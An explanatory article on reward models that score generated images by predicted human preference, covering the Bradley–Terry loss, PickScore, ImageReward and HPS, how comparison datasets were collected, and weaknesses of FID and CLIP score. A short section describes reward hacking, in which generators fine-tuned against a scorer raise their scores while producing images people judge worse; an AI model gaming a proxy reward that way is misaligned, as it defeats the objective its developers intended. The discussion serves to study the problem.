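# Multimodal reward models trained on human preferences over images, video and audio

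## What a preference scorer is and what it is used for

A preference scorer is a model that predicts which generated images, videos or sounds people will prefer. Most scorers take one output and its prompt and return a single number, but some take two outputs and predict which one people will prefer. The usual technical name is *reward model*, a term from reinforcement learning, where the reward is the number that training tries to raise.

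Preference scorers learn from comparisons. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application in which a user types a prompt, looks at two images and clicks the better one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one for another comparison. A click shows which image the user preferred, but not by how much or why. More than 580,000 such examples were enough to train a scorer called PickScore. Its network starts with weights that were not trained on these choices, and each click is used to adjust them so that the chosen image scores slightly higher relative to the other. Because the same weights score every image for every prompt, an adjustment that favors a well-drawn paw in one comparison also affects the scores of images with paws that no one has compared.

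### The models involved

A generator can produce different images from the same prompt because it starts from random noise. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real images. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes it over many small steps, with the prompt guiding each step. A flow-matching model instead learns to predict which direction to move at each point on the way from noise to image, and it generates an image by following those predictions. Dozens of steps are common, though Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) converted multi-step generators into single-step ones in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*.

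A scorer also needs a way to relate a picture to a sentence, and the first scorers used existing networks for this. CLIP has an image network and a text network, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web moved the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart, so the angle between two embeddings indicates how well a caption fits a picture. PickScore builds on CLIP, while ImageReward builds on BLIP, a related pretrained network. Developers can also use vision-language models, which are language models that accept images or video as input. They can ask such a model whether a picture shows the right number of dogs, or train it to produce a score.

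### From choices to scores

Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of output $y$ on prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives nearly 1. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Multiply the probabilities of all those choices, take the negative logarithm, and the product becomes a sum with one term per comparison:

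$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the winner and $r_l$ that of the loser. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, trained their scorer on exactly this loss. It amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

Suppose the scorer gives the chosen teddy bear 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8) \approx 0.69$, so the predicted chance of the person's actual choice is 69 percent. The loss is $-\log 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the person had chosen the other bear, the predicted chance of that choice would have been 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. The strength of the correction to the score gap is one minus the predicted chance of the choice, so it is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69, more than twice as large, in the second.

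Disagreement between people keeps the score gap from growing without limit. If 69% of people pick the first bear, the total loss is smallest when the scores differ by $\log(0.69/0.31)$, which is 0.8 again. A score gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote would be, not how much better one picture is. A small flaw that everyone notices produces a large gap. If a drastic difference in style splits opinion evenly, there is no gap.

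The model simplifies preferences in other ways too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its main limits: it can't represent ties, it assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, and it combines all of an output's qualities into one number. An image scorer, for example, has to weigh an extra finger against a missing hat on the same scale.

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to both bears' scores gives 6.2 and 5.4, and the prediction is still 0.69. The zero point is a convention, which *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets by requiring all scores to sum to zero, so a negative score doesn't mean an image is bad. A scorer could also add a different constant $c(x)$ for every prompt $x$ without changing any prediction about two images for the same prompt. A bear scoring 1.2 therefore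 isn't necessarily better than a bicycle scoring 0.4 if the two images answer different prompts. Comparisons across prompts could determine these constants, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason against collecting them, but ImageReward and PickScore were trained on comparisons between images for the same prompt.

### Earlier measures

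Before scorers existed, developers mostly reported the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). To compute it, one passes a set of real images through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, and records the activations of a late layer. One then does the same with generated images, 50,000 of them in the original work. Each set yields a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and FID is the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those values ($r$ for real, $g$ for generated):

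$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower score is better. The formula ignores the prompt, so a generator that swapped cats and dogs in every request would score just as well, provided the pictures were good and it received equal numbers of both requests. The formula also doesn't score individual images, so it can't be used to compare two of them. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) points out that the features are also a weakness, because training a network for recognition makes it insensitive to texture and sharpness, which people notice at once.

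FID can even get worse as images get better. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, ran one generator with 15 to 50 denoising steps. More steps generally gave better images. FID improved when the real images were one of two collections of faces, but it got worse against COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet, whose pictures vary far more. On those varied collections, FID followed the variety of the generated images more closely than their individual quality. Lee and Pak measured quality with ImageReward rather than human judges, so their result depends on a scorer. Yang and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on one. Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set get an FID of 1.68 against the training set, and many recent generators get around 1.5 or less, even though people can still tell the generated pictures from photographs.

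CLIP score takes the prompt into account. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed it in *CLIPScore* to judge machine-written captions for existing images. The score is $2.5 \times \max(\cos(c,v), 0)$, where $c$ and $v$ are the CLIP embeddings of the caption and image. The cosines they observed ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so they multiplied by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1. Developers of image generators later used the score to judge images against their prompts.

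CLIP treats a caption much like an unordered bag of words when matching it to an image, according to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), so it has trouble telling "an orange square and a blue triangle" from the same caption with the colours swapped. It also counts badly, which is one reason *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper on Google's Imagen generator, used human raters. CLIP was trained to match captions to pictures, not to judge whether a picture is attractive or a hand has five fingers.

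Xu and colleagues themselves ranked the outputs of six generators on 100 prompts from real users, and compared their rankings with those from CLIP score and FID.

| Generator | People | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1-base | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DALL-E 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

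The rank correlation with people's preferences is 0.60 for CLIP score and 0.09 for FID. The sample is only six generators, and FID was measured on COCO captions while people judged images for users' prompts, which may explain some of the mismatch. Kirstain and colleagues removed that difference by having people judge images made for COCO captions too. Across three generators at three settings each, FID's correlation with human preference was −0.900, meaning that systems people rated lower tended to have better FID. They suspect the cause is the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers generation. High values give vivid pictures, which people tend to like but which look less like COCO's amateur photographs. If so, the negative correlation is partly due to the settings chosen, and another set of generators might show a weaker one.

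The LAION aesthetic predictor came closest to a preference scorer. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes it as a linear model on CLIP image embeddings that predicts how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. It does not take the prompt as input, so it does not penalize an attractive image for showing the wrong thing. Its training data also came from narrow sources. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced about 60 percent of the training images to an English-language photography contest site and the rest to sets rated by small groups of AI enthusiasts. The predictor gave scores of 6.5 or higher to 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic cityscapes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. Contest voters judged each photograph against a theme, so scores from different themes were not comparable,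 but training treated them as if they were.

On held-out comparisons from Pick-a-Pic, the predictor scored 56.8 percent, the same as random guessing, while a CLIP model scored 60.8 percent. The scoring gives half a point when either the person's choice or the model's prediction is a tie.

### Four uses

The most direct use of a scorer is ranking generators. An evaluator gives every generator the same prompts, scores the outputs and compares the averages. The unknown constant $c(x)$ contributes equally to each generator's average, so it cancels in the comparison. It doesn't cancel when the prompts differ, so comparing averages from papers with different prompt lists is of little use.

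Choosing the best of *n* outputs also compares only outputs for the same prompt. The generator makes *n* images and the scorer selects the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt to select one, varying the starting noise and adding stock phrases to the prompt. People preferred the image PickScore selected to an ordinary single output 71.4 percent of the time.

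Filtering data means scoring a large collection and keeping the items above a threshold. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on a LAION subset of about 600 million images that the aesthetic predictor had scored at 5 or more. A single threshold is harder to justify with a Bradley–Terry scorer than with a predictor of ratings from 1 to 10, whose ratings are meant to share a common scale. Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which can put every output for one prompt above the threshold and every output for another below it.

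Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured the effect on reward models for text. Keeping the top 30 percent of a pool by raw score gave responses with an average helpfulness of 3.20 to 3.33 out of 4, against 2.83 for a random pick, so the scores carried some information across prompts, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee this. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt the same but lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses for all six of their main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In a separate training experiment, the model that was most accurate within prompts (76.1 percent of pairs against 75.3) selected a worse set than a model whose training had also included each prompt's average rating. A developer who uses preference accuracy to choose a scorer for filtering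 may therefore choose the wrong one. These experiments don't show whether image scorers behave the same way.

Fine-tuning trains the generator itself to raise the score of its images. Some methods pass the scorer's gradient back through the image into the generator's weights, and others use reinforcement learning, which needs only the score. Either way, the generator learns to produce high-scoring images on the first attempt, so there is no need to generate a hundred and discard ninety-nine.

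### Exploitation

A scorer only approximates human judgement, so a generator's score can rise while people judge its outputs no better, or worse. This is exploitation, which most papers call reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines it more generally as optimising an imperfect proxy at the expense of the true objective.

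A scorer's errors matter much more in fine-tuning than in ranking. Each score can be treated as the true preference plus an error. Ranking averages scores over many images from each generator, so random errors largely cancel. A consistent bias, such as one towards vivid colour, remains, but the images were made without reference to the scorer and so weren't optimised to exploit it. Best-of-*n* selection does favour images whose errors raise their scores, but it can only choose from the images sampled. An image so odd that the generator produces it once in a million attempts has about a one in ten thousand chance of appearing among 100 samples.

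Fine-tuning removes that limit because it changes how likely the generator is to produce each image. Every update makes high-scoring images more common, whether people would like them or the scorer overrates them, and after thousands of updates a one-in-a-million image can become typical. By then the generator is making images unlike any in the scorer's training comparisons, so no human choices have corrected the scorer's errors on them. Hong and colleagues, for example, found duplicated limbs and warped objects with every scorer they trained against. The same scorer is then a poor measure of the result, because the generator has partly learned to produce images that the scorer overrates.

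## Collecting human comparisons of images

A scorer learns people's preferences only from the choices in its training data, so how researchers collect those choices limits what it can predict. Researchers must decide who judges, whose prompts the judges see, which generators make the images, what instructions the judges get, whether a tie counts as an answer, and what to do when people disagree. The collections used to train the best-known image scorers differ in these decisions: ImageReward's data, Pick-a-Pic, three versions of the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), and the votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare generators.

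### Who judges

Pick-a-Pic relies on volunteers who wanted to make images anyway. Kirstain and colleagues recruited them on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. The researchers did not train the volunteers, so they monitored and restricted their use of the application. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and could make 1,000 choices before the researchers raised their limit. The researchers banned anyone who ran several copies of the application at once, chose implausibly fast or generated pornographic and similar material. The 583,747 training examples come from 4,375 users, an average of about 133 each.

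HPD v1 also used the choices of ordinary users, this time on the chat platform Discord. It contains about 25,000 choices, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023).

Xu and colleagues hired annotators for ImageReward through an annotation company. Candidates studied a written guide with examples, then took a test. The researchers rejected candidates whose answers agreed too little with the researchers' own answers or with those of the majority of annotators. Inspectors then checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones. This process screens out careless people but also favors those who share the researchers' view of a good image.

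For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues used 50 contractors to label images and 7 to check the work. Candidates had to rank 300 groups of images as an entry test. Because preference is subjective, candidates whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still get the job by explaining their choices, and 61 percent of candidates were hired. Labelers earned 20 yuan an hour. Wu and colleagues describe them as average people without training in art, although a table in the same paper lists them as experts. Kirstain and colleagues also use the word "expert" for the annotators they compared with PickScore, who were their friends and colleagues.

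For HPD v3, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images. Prospective annotators had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6 percent of the time. The 80 percent threshold is also the rate at which the artists agreed with one another.

### Whose prompts they judge

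ImageReward's prompts come from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion, along with the resulting images. Because a random sample would mostly repeat the most popular subjects, Xu and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, linked it to its 150 nearest neighbors, and repeatedly picked prompts from neighborhoods they had not yet sampled. This gave 10,000 prompts, of which 8,878 produced valid annotations. People are still the most common subject, with 3,360 prompts, followed by art with 2,407.

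Such prompts are full of style words. About 15 percent of those in DiffusionDB name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5 percent contain "artstation", a website for artists. Wu and colleagues object that a generator can't respond to these words unless its training data included them. They also found contradictory prompts, such as one that combined "renaissance oil painting" with hyperrealism, which leave a judge unsure what would count as a match.

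ChatGPT rewrote the DiffusionDB prompts for HPD v2. Its instructions were to remove anything unrelated to the main content, including resolution, lighting, artists and websites, and to describe the rest in one sentence. The prompt for a renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis became "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." Images are easier to judge against the new prompt, but it no longer mentions an oil painting. Another published example keeps the request for a digital painting, so ChatGPT did not treat requests for a medium consistently. Comparisons made with prompts like the Isis one can show which picture people like, but not which generator follows a request for a style. Another 28,172 training prompts are captions of ordinary photographs from COCO.

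Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, and many comparisons share the same one. Wu and colleagues found that prompts occurring more than 50 times make up only 4.7 percent of the distinct prompts but account for 34.9 percent of the examples. The application's design probably contributes to this, since a user who keeps clicking adds one comparison after another for the same prompt. To reduce the effect, Kirstain and colleagues gave examples with more frequent prompts less weight in training. Their validation and test sets contain one example per prompt, each prompt from a different user.

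Open prompts also led to a much more serious problem, the presence of child sexual abuse material in a public preference dataset. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) discovered it with an auditing method they developed in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, in which an object detector labels the contents of images and the auditor examines which labels are common and which occur together. The dataset had been used to train a scorer in active use, and Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, identify it as Pick-a-Pic. Kirstain and colleagues had blocked prompts that contained phrases on a list, and they warned that some unsafe images remained. The list checked only the words of a prompt, and an image can contain abuse when its prompt uses none of the listed phrases. Because such material is illegal and the dataset was public, the finding matters to everyone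 who downloaded the images as well as to the people who collected them.

Wu and colleagues filtered their DiffusionDB prompts more strictly. They removed prompts a classifier rated unsafe, then passed the rest through DALL-E 2's safety checker. They still expected a very small amount of inappropriate content to remain.

### Which images they compare

The first three collections contain almost only images from Stable Diffusion and its variants, so they can't show whether a scorer trained on them also works for other generators. HPD v2 was meant to test this. Its training set has images from four generators and real COCO photographs, and its test set adds five generators that the scorer has not seen.

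The choice of generators also determines how hard the comparisons are. Wu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed 93.1 percent of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2 percent of the time when comparing it with version 1.4. A collector can therefore get high agreement by pairing good generators with bad ones, but such pairs contain little information about what separates two good images. The images may also differ in simpler ways, such as resolution. The GLIDE images were 256 pixels wide and the Stable Diffusion images 512, and Wu and colleagues did not study how this affected the choices.

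By 2025 most of these generators were out of date. Ma and colleagues extended HPD v2 with images from newer ones, such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and with 57,759 photographs meant to represent the upper end of quality. They found that the open-source aesthetic predictor strongly favored oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 annotated images and used it to choose the photographs. A vision-language model then captioned each photograph, and the generators made images from the captions. This gives the photograph an advantage in prompt fidelity, because the caption was written to describe it.

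The third part of HPD v3 consists of 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator that people used through Discord. Midjourney made four images for each prompt, and the user picked one. Ma and colleagues turned these picks into pairs.

### What the judges are told

Pick-a-Pic's users chose the image they preferred, while the paid annotators followed written rules on whether attractiveness or accuracy should count more when the two conflicted.

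ImageReward's annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for prompt fidelity, realism and overall quality, and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies, blur and violence. They then ranked the images, and the software rejected any ranking that contradicted their ratings. For most prompts, their guide puts realism and harmlessness above prompt fidelity, so a well-formed image that omits something in the prompt usually ranks above a deformed one that includes it.

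As an exception, an image that clearly matches the prompt better ranks higher even if it is slightly less realistic or less harmless, unless its faults fall in a "sensitive area" such as a person's body. The exception could cover an extra table leg but not an extra human leg. The guide also treats needless repetition of an object as a milder fault than other failures of realism, but if two images match the prompt about equally well, the more realistic one must still rank at least one step higher. If two images match the prompt equally well and are harmful in different ways, the one more likely to harm the user ranks lower, and the annotator marks a tie if that is unclear. In borderline cases, annotators should consider which image they would prefer to receive from an AI painter.

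Wu and colleagues set a similar order of priorities for HPD v2. A more attractive and realistic image beats one that follows the prompt more closely, and an image also wins if the other is badly distorted or blurred. Prompt fidelity decides only when the images are about equally appealing. In their example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns. An image of a cat with elf-like ears instead of horns wins because the other image has severe structural errors. The HPD v3 instructions tell annotators not to consider only how well an image fits the text, but to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics too.

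A scorer trained on these rankings therefore learns both a priority that researchers wrote down and the annotators' own taste. If it scores a beautiful image that ignores half the prompt above a plain one that follows the prompt, it may be accurately predicting how the annotators ranked images under those rules.

### Rankings, single choices and ties

Ranking a few images produces many comparisons. Ranking four images gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives up to 36. The pairs are not independent, because a labeler who misjudges one image out of four can get three of the six pairs wrong. Picking only the best of four, as HPD v1's users did, gives three comparisons, each between the winner and another image, and leaves the order of the other three unknown.

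Kirstain and colleagues piloted three formats for Pick-a-Pic: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. The last did best on user engagement and agreement between raters. For a tie, PickScore's training sets a target of one half for each image, which pushes their scores closer together.

ImageReward's annotators sorted between four and nine images into five slots, with no more than two images in a slot. Two images in the same slot are tied and produce no training comparison. With nine images, at least four slots must hold two, so the ranking gives at most 32 comparisons instead of 36. The limit also stops annotators from rating all the images equal. The training part of HPD v2 has no ties, since its 107,515 groups of four images give 645,090 comparisons, which is all six possible pairs in each group. Its labelers therefore had to rank one image above another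 even when they saw no difference.

### When judges disagree

In most of these datasets, including ImageReward, Pick-a-Pic and the training part of HPD v2, only one person judged each comparison. Disagreement therefore appears only indirectly, when different people make opposite choices on similar images. But Wu and colleagues had ten people judge each of the 400 groups of images in the HPD v2 test set, which accounts for 153,000 of the dataset's 798,090 choices.

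Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in HPD v3, except for the Midjourney pairs, which have only the original user's choice. Ma and colleagues give 90 percent agreement as the threshold for the annotated dataset. To train their scorer, HPSv3, they used only annotated pairs with a confidence of at least 95 percent. In one published example, eight of nine annotators agreed (88.9 percent) but the confidence was 0.98, so confidence is not simply the share of votes. They also report average agreement of 76.5 percent for HPD v3 and 59.9 percent for HPD v2. The 76.5 percent figure is below both thresholds, so it presumably includes pairs that they later dropped or uses a different measure.

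Dropping pairs with low agreement removes both careless clicks and honest disagreement. Suppose nine people judge each pair, and the collector keeps it if at least eight agree. The collector would keep about 93 percent of pairs on which the public would split 95 to 5, but only about 7 percent of pairs on which it would split 60 to 40. The 60-to-40 pairs that remain look nearly unanimous, and about one in twenty of them has the less popular image as the winner.

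Filtering out pairs on which annotators disagree removes many comparisons between two good images, since agreement in HPD v2 was lowest between generators of similar quality. Those are the comparisons that matter when a developer uses a scorer to pick the best of many outputs from a single generator. The filter also removes pairs that divide people by taste. If half of the annotators like painterly portraits and half like photographic ones, it discards direct comparisons between the two styles, and which style the scorer rates higher then depends on what it learned from other pairs.

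The filter also removes information about how lopsided the vote was. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60–40 split corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 and a 95–5 split to a gap of 2.94, but both count as simple wins if the training data record only the majority's choice. A collector could instead keep every pair and record the share of votes for each image. PickScore's loss already accepts a half-and-half target for ties, so the same formula could take a 60–40 target.

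### Arena's votes

There are many more Arena votes, and they are more recent. Visitors compare two images without knowing which generators made them, and the site uses the votes to rank the generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on about 5 million votes cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026. The votes cover more than 100 generators, including commercial ones in current use. Several of the researchers work for the company that runs the site.

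Before training, they removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. Unlike removing pairs on which reliable people disagree, removing unreliable voters can leave honest differences of taste in the data, but it requires a way to tell a careless voter from one with unusual taste.

| Collection | Judges | Prompts | Images from | Judgment | People per comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
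| HPD v1 | Discord users | Discord users' | Stable Diffusion | Best of four | 1 | About 25,000 choices |
| ImageReward | Trained annotators | 8,878 from DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion | Ranking of 4 to 9, limited ties | 1 | 136,892 pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic | Volunteers | Their own | Stable Diffusion and variants | One of two, or a tie | 1 | 583,747 training examples |
| HPD v2 | 57 contractors | DiffusionDB, rewritten by ChatGPT; COCO | 9 generators and photographs | Ranking, no ties in training | 1 in training, 10 in testing | 798,090 choices |
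| HPD v3 | Annotators who passed a test set by artists; Midjourney users | HPD v2's, users' prompts and photo captions | 16 generators, Midjourney and photographs | One of two; best of four on Midjourney | 9 to 19; 1 for Midjourney | 1.17 million pairs |
| Arena | Site visitors | Visitors' | Over 100 generators | One of two, generators hidden | 1 | About 5 million votes |

The dataset sizes are not directly comparable because one ranking of four images counts as six choices in HPD v2, while one pair in HPD v3 can represent 19 people's judgments.

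### Users or trained annotators

The argument for having users compare the images is that they know what they meant. Someone who types "a knight in the rain" may have a gloomy scene in mind or a heroic one, and only that person can tell which image is closer. Kirstain and colleagues support this with a test in which their friends and coworkers tried to predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. These annotators scored 68.0 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the fact that they didn't know the user's idea or motivation.

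The test shows that outsiders predict users' choices poorly, but it doesn't show that hidden intentions are the reason. PickScore had no access to the users' intentions either, and it scored 70.5 percent. It had learned from other users' choices, and the researchers had tuned how readily it predicted a tie, which they did not do for the human annotators. With 500 test examples, the 2.5-point gap between PickScore and the annotators is also close to the sampling error. Some of the users' choices may be noisy. A better test would show users the same two images again later to measure how often they agree with themselves.

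The main argument for trained annotators is that they give researchers more control. Xu and colleagues object that online clicks are noisy and follow no consistent standard, and that users' prompts are not chosen for diversity. Wu and colleagues add that anonymity makes it hard to check quality or study bias. Paid annotators will also judge prompts that few volunteers would type, and researchers can screen those prompts in advance. Such screening might have kept the abuse material out of Pick-a-Pic.

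However, annotators' knowledge and culture limit their judgments. Annotators for ImageReward and HPD v2 worked from machine translations of the prompts, and the researchers told them to search online for names and styles they did not recognize. An annotator who has just looked up a painter is poorly placed to judge whether an image captures that painter's style. The ImageReward guide also notes that people in a Chinese cultural setting generally consider nudity inappropriate, and it allows nudity only where the prompt calls for art. Users elsewhere may have different standards.

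An experiment by Ma and colleagues gives some idea of how much the two kinds of data differ. They trained the same network separately on several collections and measured its preference accuracy on each test set. On Pick-a-Pic's test, training on Pick-a-Pic gave 70.6 percent, while training on either ImageReward's data or HPD v2 gave 64.4. On ImageReward's test, training on ImageReward's data gave 65.5 percent and training on Pick-a-Pic gave 61.0, even though Pick-a-Pic has over four times as many comparisons. The results show that more data of one kind don't replace data of the other, but they can't isolate the effect of who judged, because the collections also differ in prompts, generators and instructions.

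Users' choices are therefore better for predicting what people will pick in a similar application. Trained annotators are more useful when a developer wants scores to follow an explicit standard, such as a strict rule against deformed bodies. Users know what they intended, but they may still choose an image that doesn't follow the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, trained entirely on users' choices, sometimes favored a more attractive image over one that followed the prompt more closely. Ban and colleagues found that Arena votes contain little information about whether an image includes every requested object, and they checked for this separately.

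## Training a scorer on image comparisons

The best-known image scorers process the two images in a comparison separately, using both only to compute the loss, so the trained network can score a single image. The scorers differ in the pretrained network they start from, how they combine the prompt with the image, and what they output.

### PickScore

PickScore keeps the structure of CLIP. It starts from a large version, CLIP-H, whose text encoder turns the prompt $x$ into a vector $E_{\text{txt}}(x)$ and whose image encoder turns the image $y$ into a vector $E_{\text{img}}(y)$ of the same length. The score is

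$$r(x,y) = T \cdot \big(E_{\text{txt}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)\big)$$

CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, so the product of the two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. The temperature, $T$, is a single learned number. Without it, even a cosine gap of 0.4, about the whole range that CLIP's cosines cover, would give the higher-scoring image only a 60 percent chance of winning. With a temperature of 100, a cosine gap of 0.008 becomes a score gap of 0.8, which gives a 69 percent chance.

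The predicted probability that the first image wins, $\hat p_1$, is the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, and $\hat p_2 = 1 - \hat p_1$. Kirstain and colleagues write the user's answer as a pair of target probabilities: [1, 0] if the first image won, [0, 1] if the second did, and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the targets:

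$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i\,(\log p_i - \log \hat p_i)$$

If the first image won, the second term disappears and the loss is $-\log \hat p_1$. Ma and colleagues show that this is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss, so PickScore and ImageReward use the same loss for clear choices.

The targets make a difference when the user declares a tie. Suppose the scores differ by 0.8, so the predicted probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. The loss is

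$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.69} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.31} \approx -0.161 + 0.239 = 0.078$$

When two images are tied, the update narrows the gap between their scores with a strength of 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19. The loss is zero only when the scores are equal, and it rises to 0.86 for a gap of 3. When one image is the clear winner, widening the gap in its favor always lowers the loss.

The weight of each training example is inversely proportional to the number of examples with the same prompt, so a prompt with 50 examples has about as much total influence as a prompt with one.

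Kirstain and colleagues trained the scorer for 4,000 updates on 128 examples each. That is 512,000 examples, less than one pass through the training set, and it took under an hour on eight A100 GPUs. They measured accuracy on the validation set every 100 updates and kept the most accurate version.

Pick-a-Pic also tested a loss closer to CLIP's original one, in which the preferred image had to outscore every other image in the batch, including images made for other prompts. This was meant to preserve CLIP's general abilities, but accuracy on the Pick-a-Pic test set was only 65.2 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the simpler loss. A likely reason is that telling an image of a panda from images of sneakers and castles is easy and teaches the network little about which of two pandas people prefer.

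### HPS v2

HPS v2 uses the same starting network and loss as PickScore, but trains on HPD v2, whose images come from a wider range of generators. Training takes 4,000 updates of 128 examples each. Wu and colleagues retrained only the last 20 layers of the image encoder and the last 11 of the text encoder, because the earlier layers of such networks mostly detect general features, which training on a limited set of comparisons could damage. They chose the training settings, including the number of layers to retrain, to maximize accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, so the scorer's accuracy on that set somewhat overstates how well it would do on new comparisons.

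Although only one person judged each training comparison, the scorer learns something like an average preference. Suppose 70 percent of annotators prefer bright landscapes to dark ones. A scorer that always picks the bright landscape matches a randomly chosen annotator's choice 70 percent of the time, while two randomly chosen annotators agree only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A scorer with no information about a person can therefore match that person's choices more often than another person would.

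### What separate encoders can miss

In both PickScore and HPS v2, the image encoder computes its vector without access to the prompt, so that one vector has to contain whatever any prompt might mention. Suppose the prompt is "a black cat to the left of a white dog". If the image vector represents a cat, a dog, black and white, but not which animal has which color, an image of a white cat and a black dog will score about the same as a correct one. Even if the image vector contains the pairing, the text vector must represent it in a matching way, because only the dot product combines the two.

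A network that processes the text and image together can keep separate vectors for different parts of the image and weight them by their relevance to the prompt, so it can check the cat's color against the word "black". But it takes more computation, because it has to process the prompt again with every image. With separate encoders, a developer ranking 100 images for one prompt can compute the text vector once and reuse it.

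### ImageReward

ImageReward gets this ability from BLIP. BLIP's image encoder divides the image into patches and produces a vector for each one. Its text encoder has 12 layers, which combine the words with the patches through an operation called cross-attention. For each word, the layer computes a query vector $q$, and for each patch $j$ it computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The result for the word is a weighted average of the patch values:

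$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. The layer adds this average to the word's own vector. If earlier layers have linked "black" to "cat", the query for "black" can give most of the weight to the patches that show the cat and bring in information about their color. A small output network, called a multilayer perceptron, then turns the combined features into one number.

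Xu and colleagues found that this network quickly overfit, matching the training comparisons closely but becoming worse at predicting new ones. The training set has over 100,000 pairs, but they come from only about 8,400 prompts, and many share an image. A network with hundreds of millions of weights can memorize much of such a set. Xu and colleagues therefore froze some of the transformer layers, leaving their weights unchanged during training. They got the best results by freezing 70 percent of these layers, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 64. Accuracy was also sensitive to the learning rate and batch size.

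To test the choice of BLIP, Xu and colleagues also put an output network on CLIP and trained it in a similar way. With 8,000 prompts, the CLIP version reached an accuracy of 62.98 percent and the BLIP version 65.14 percent. Joint processing may explain the gap, but they point out that BLIP was also pretrained on different data, which its developers had improved by removing poor captions and adding generated ones. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

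### HPSv3

HPSv3 starts from Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and the language model processes these together with the vectors for the prompt's words. A multilayer perceptron then produces the output. Ma and colleagues trained all the weights for two passes through 1.5 million comparisons on 48 GPUs. Their new annotations supply 652,000 of these, and the rest come from Pick-a-Pic (350,000), HPD v2 (250,000), Midjourney users (150,000) and ImageReward's data (120,000). They chose the HPD v2 comparisons using a filtering model trained on a small, manually selected set.

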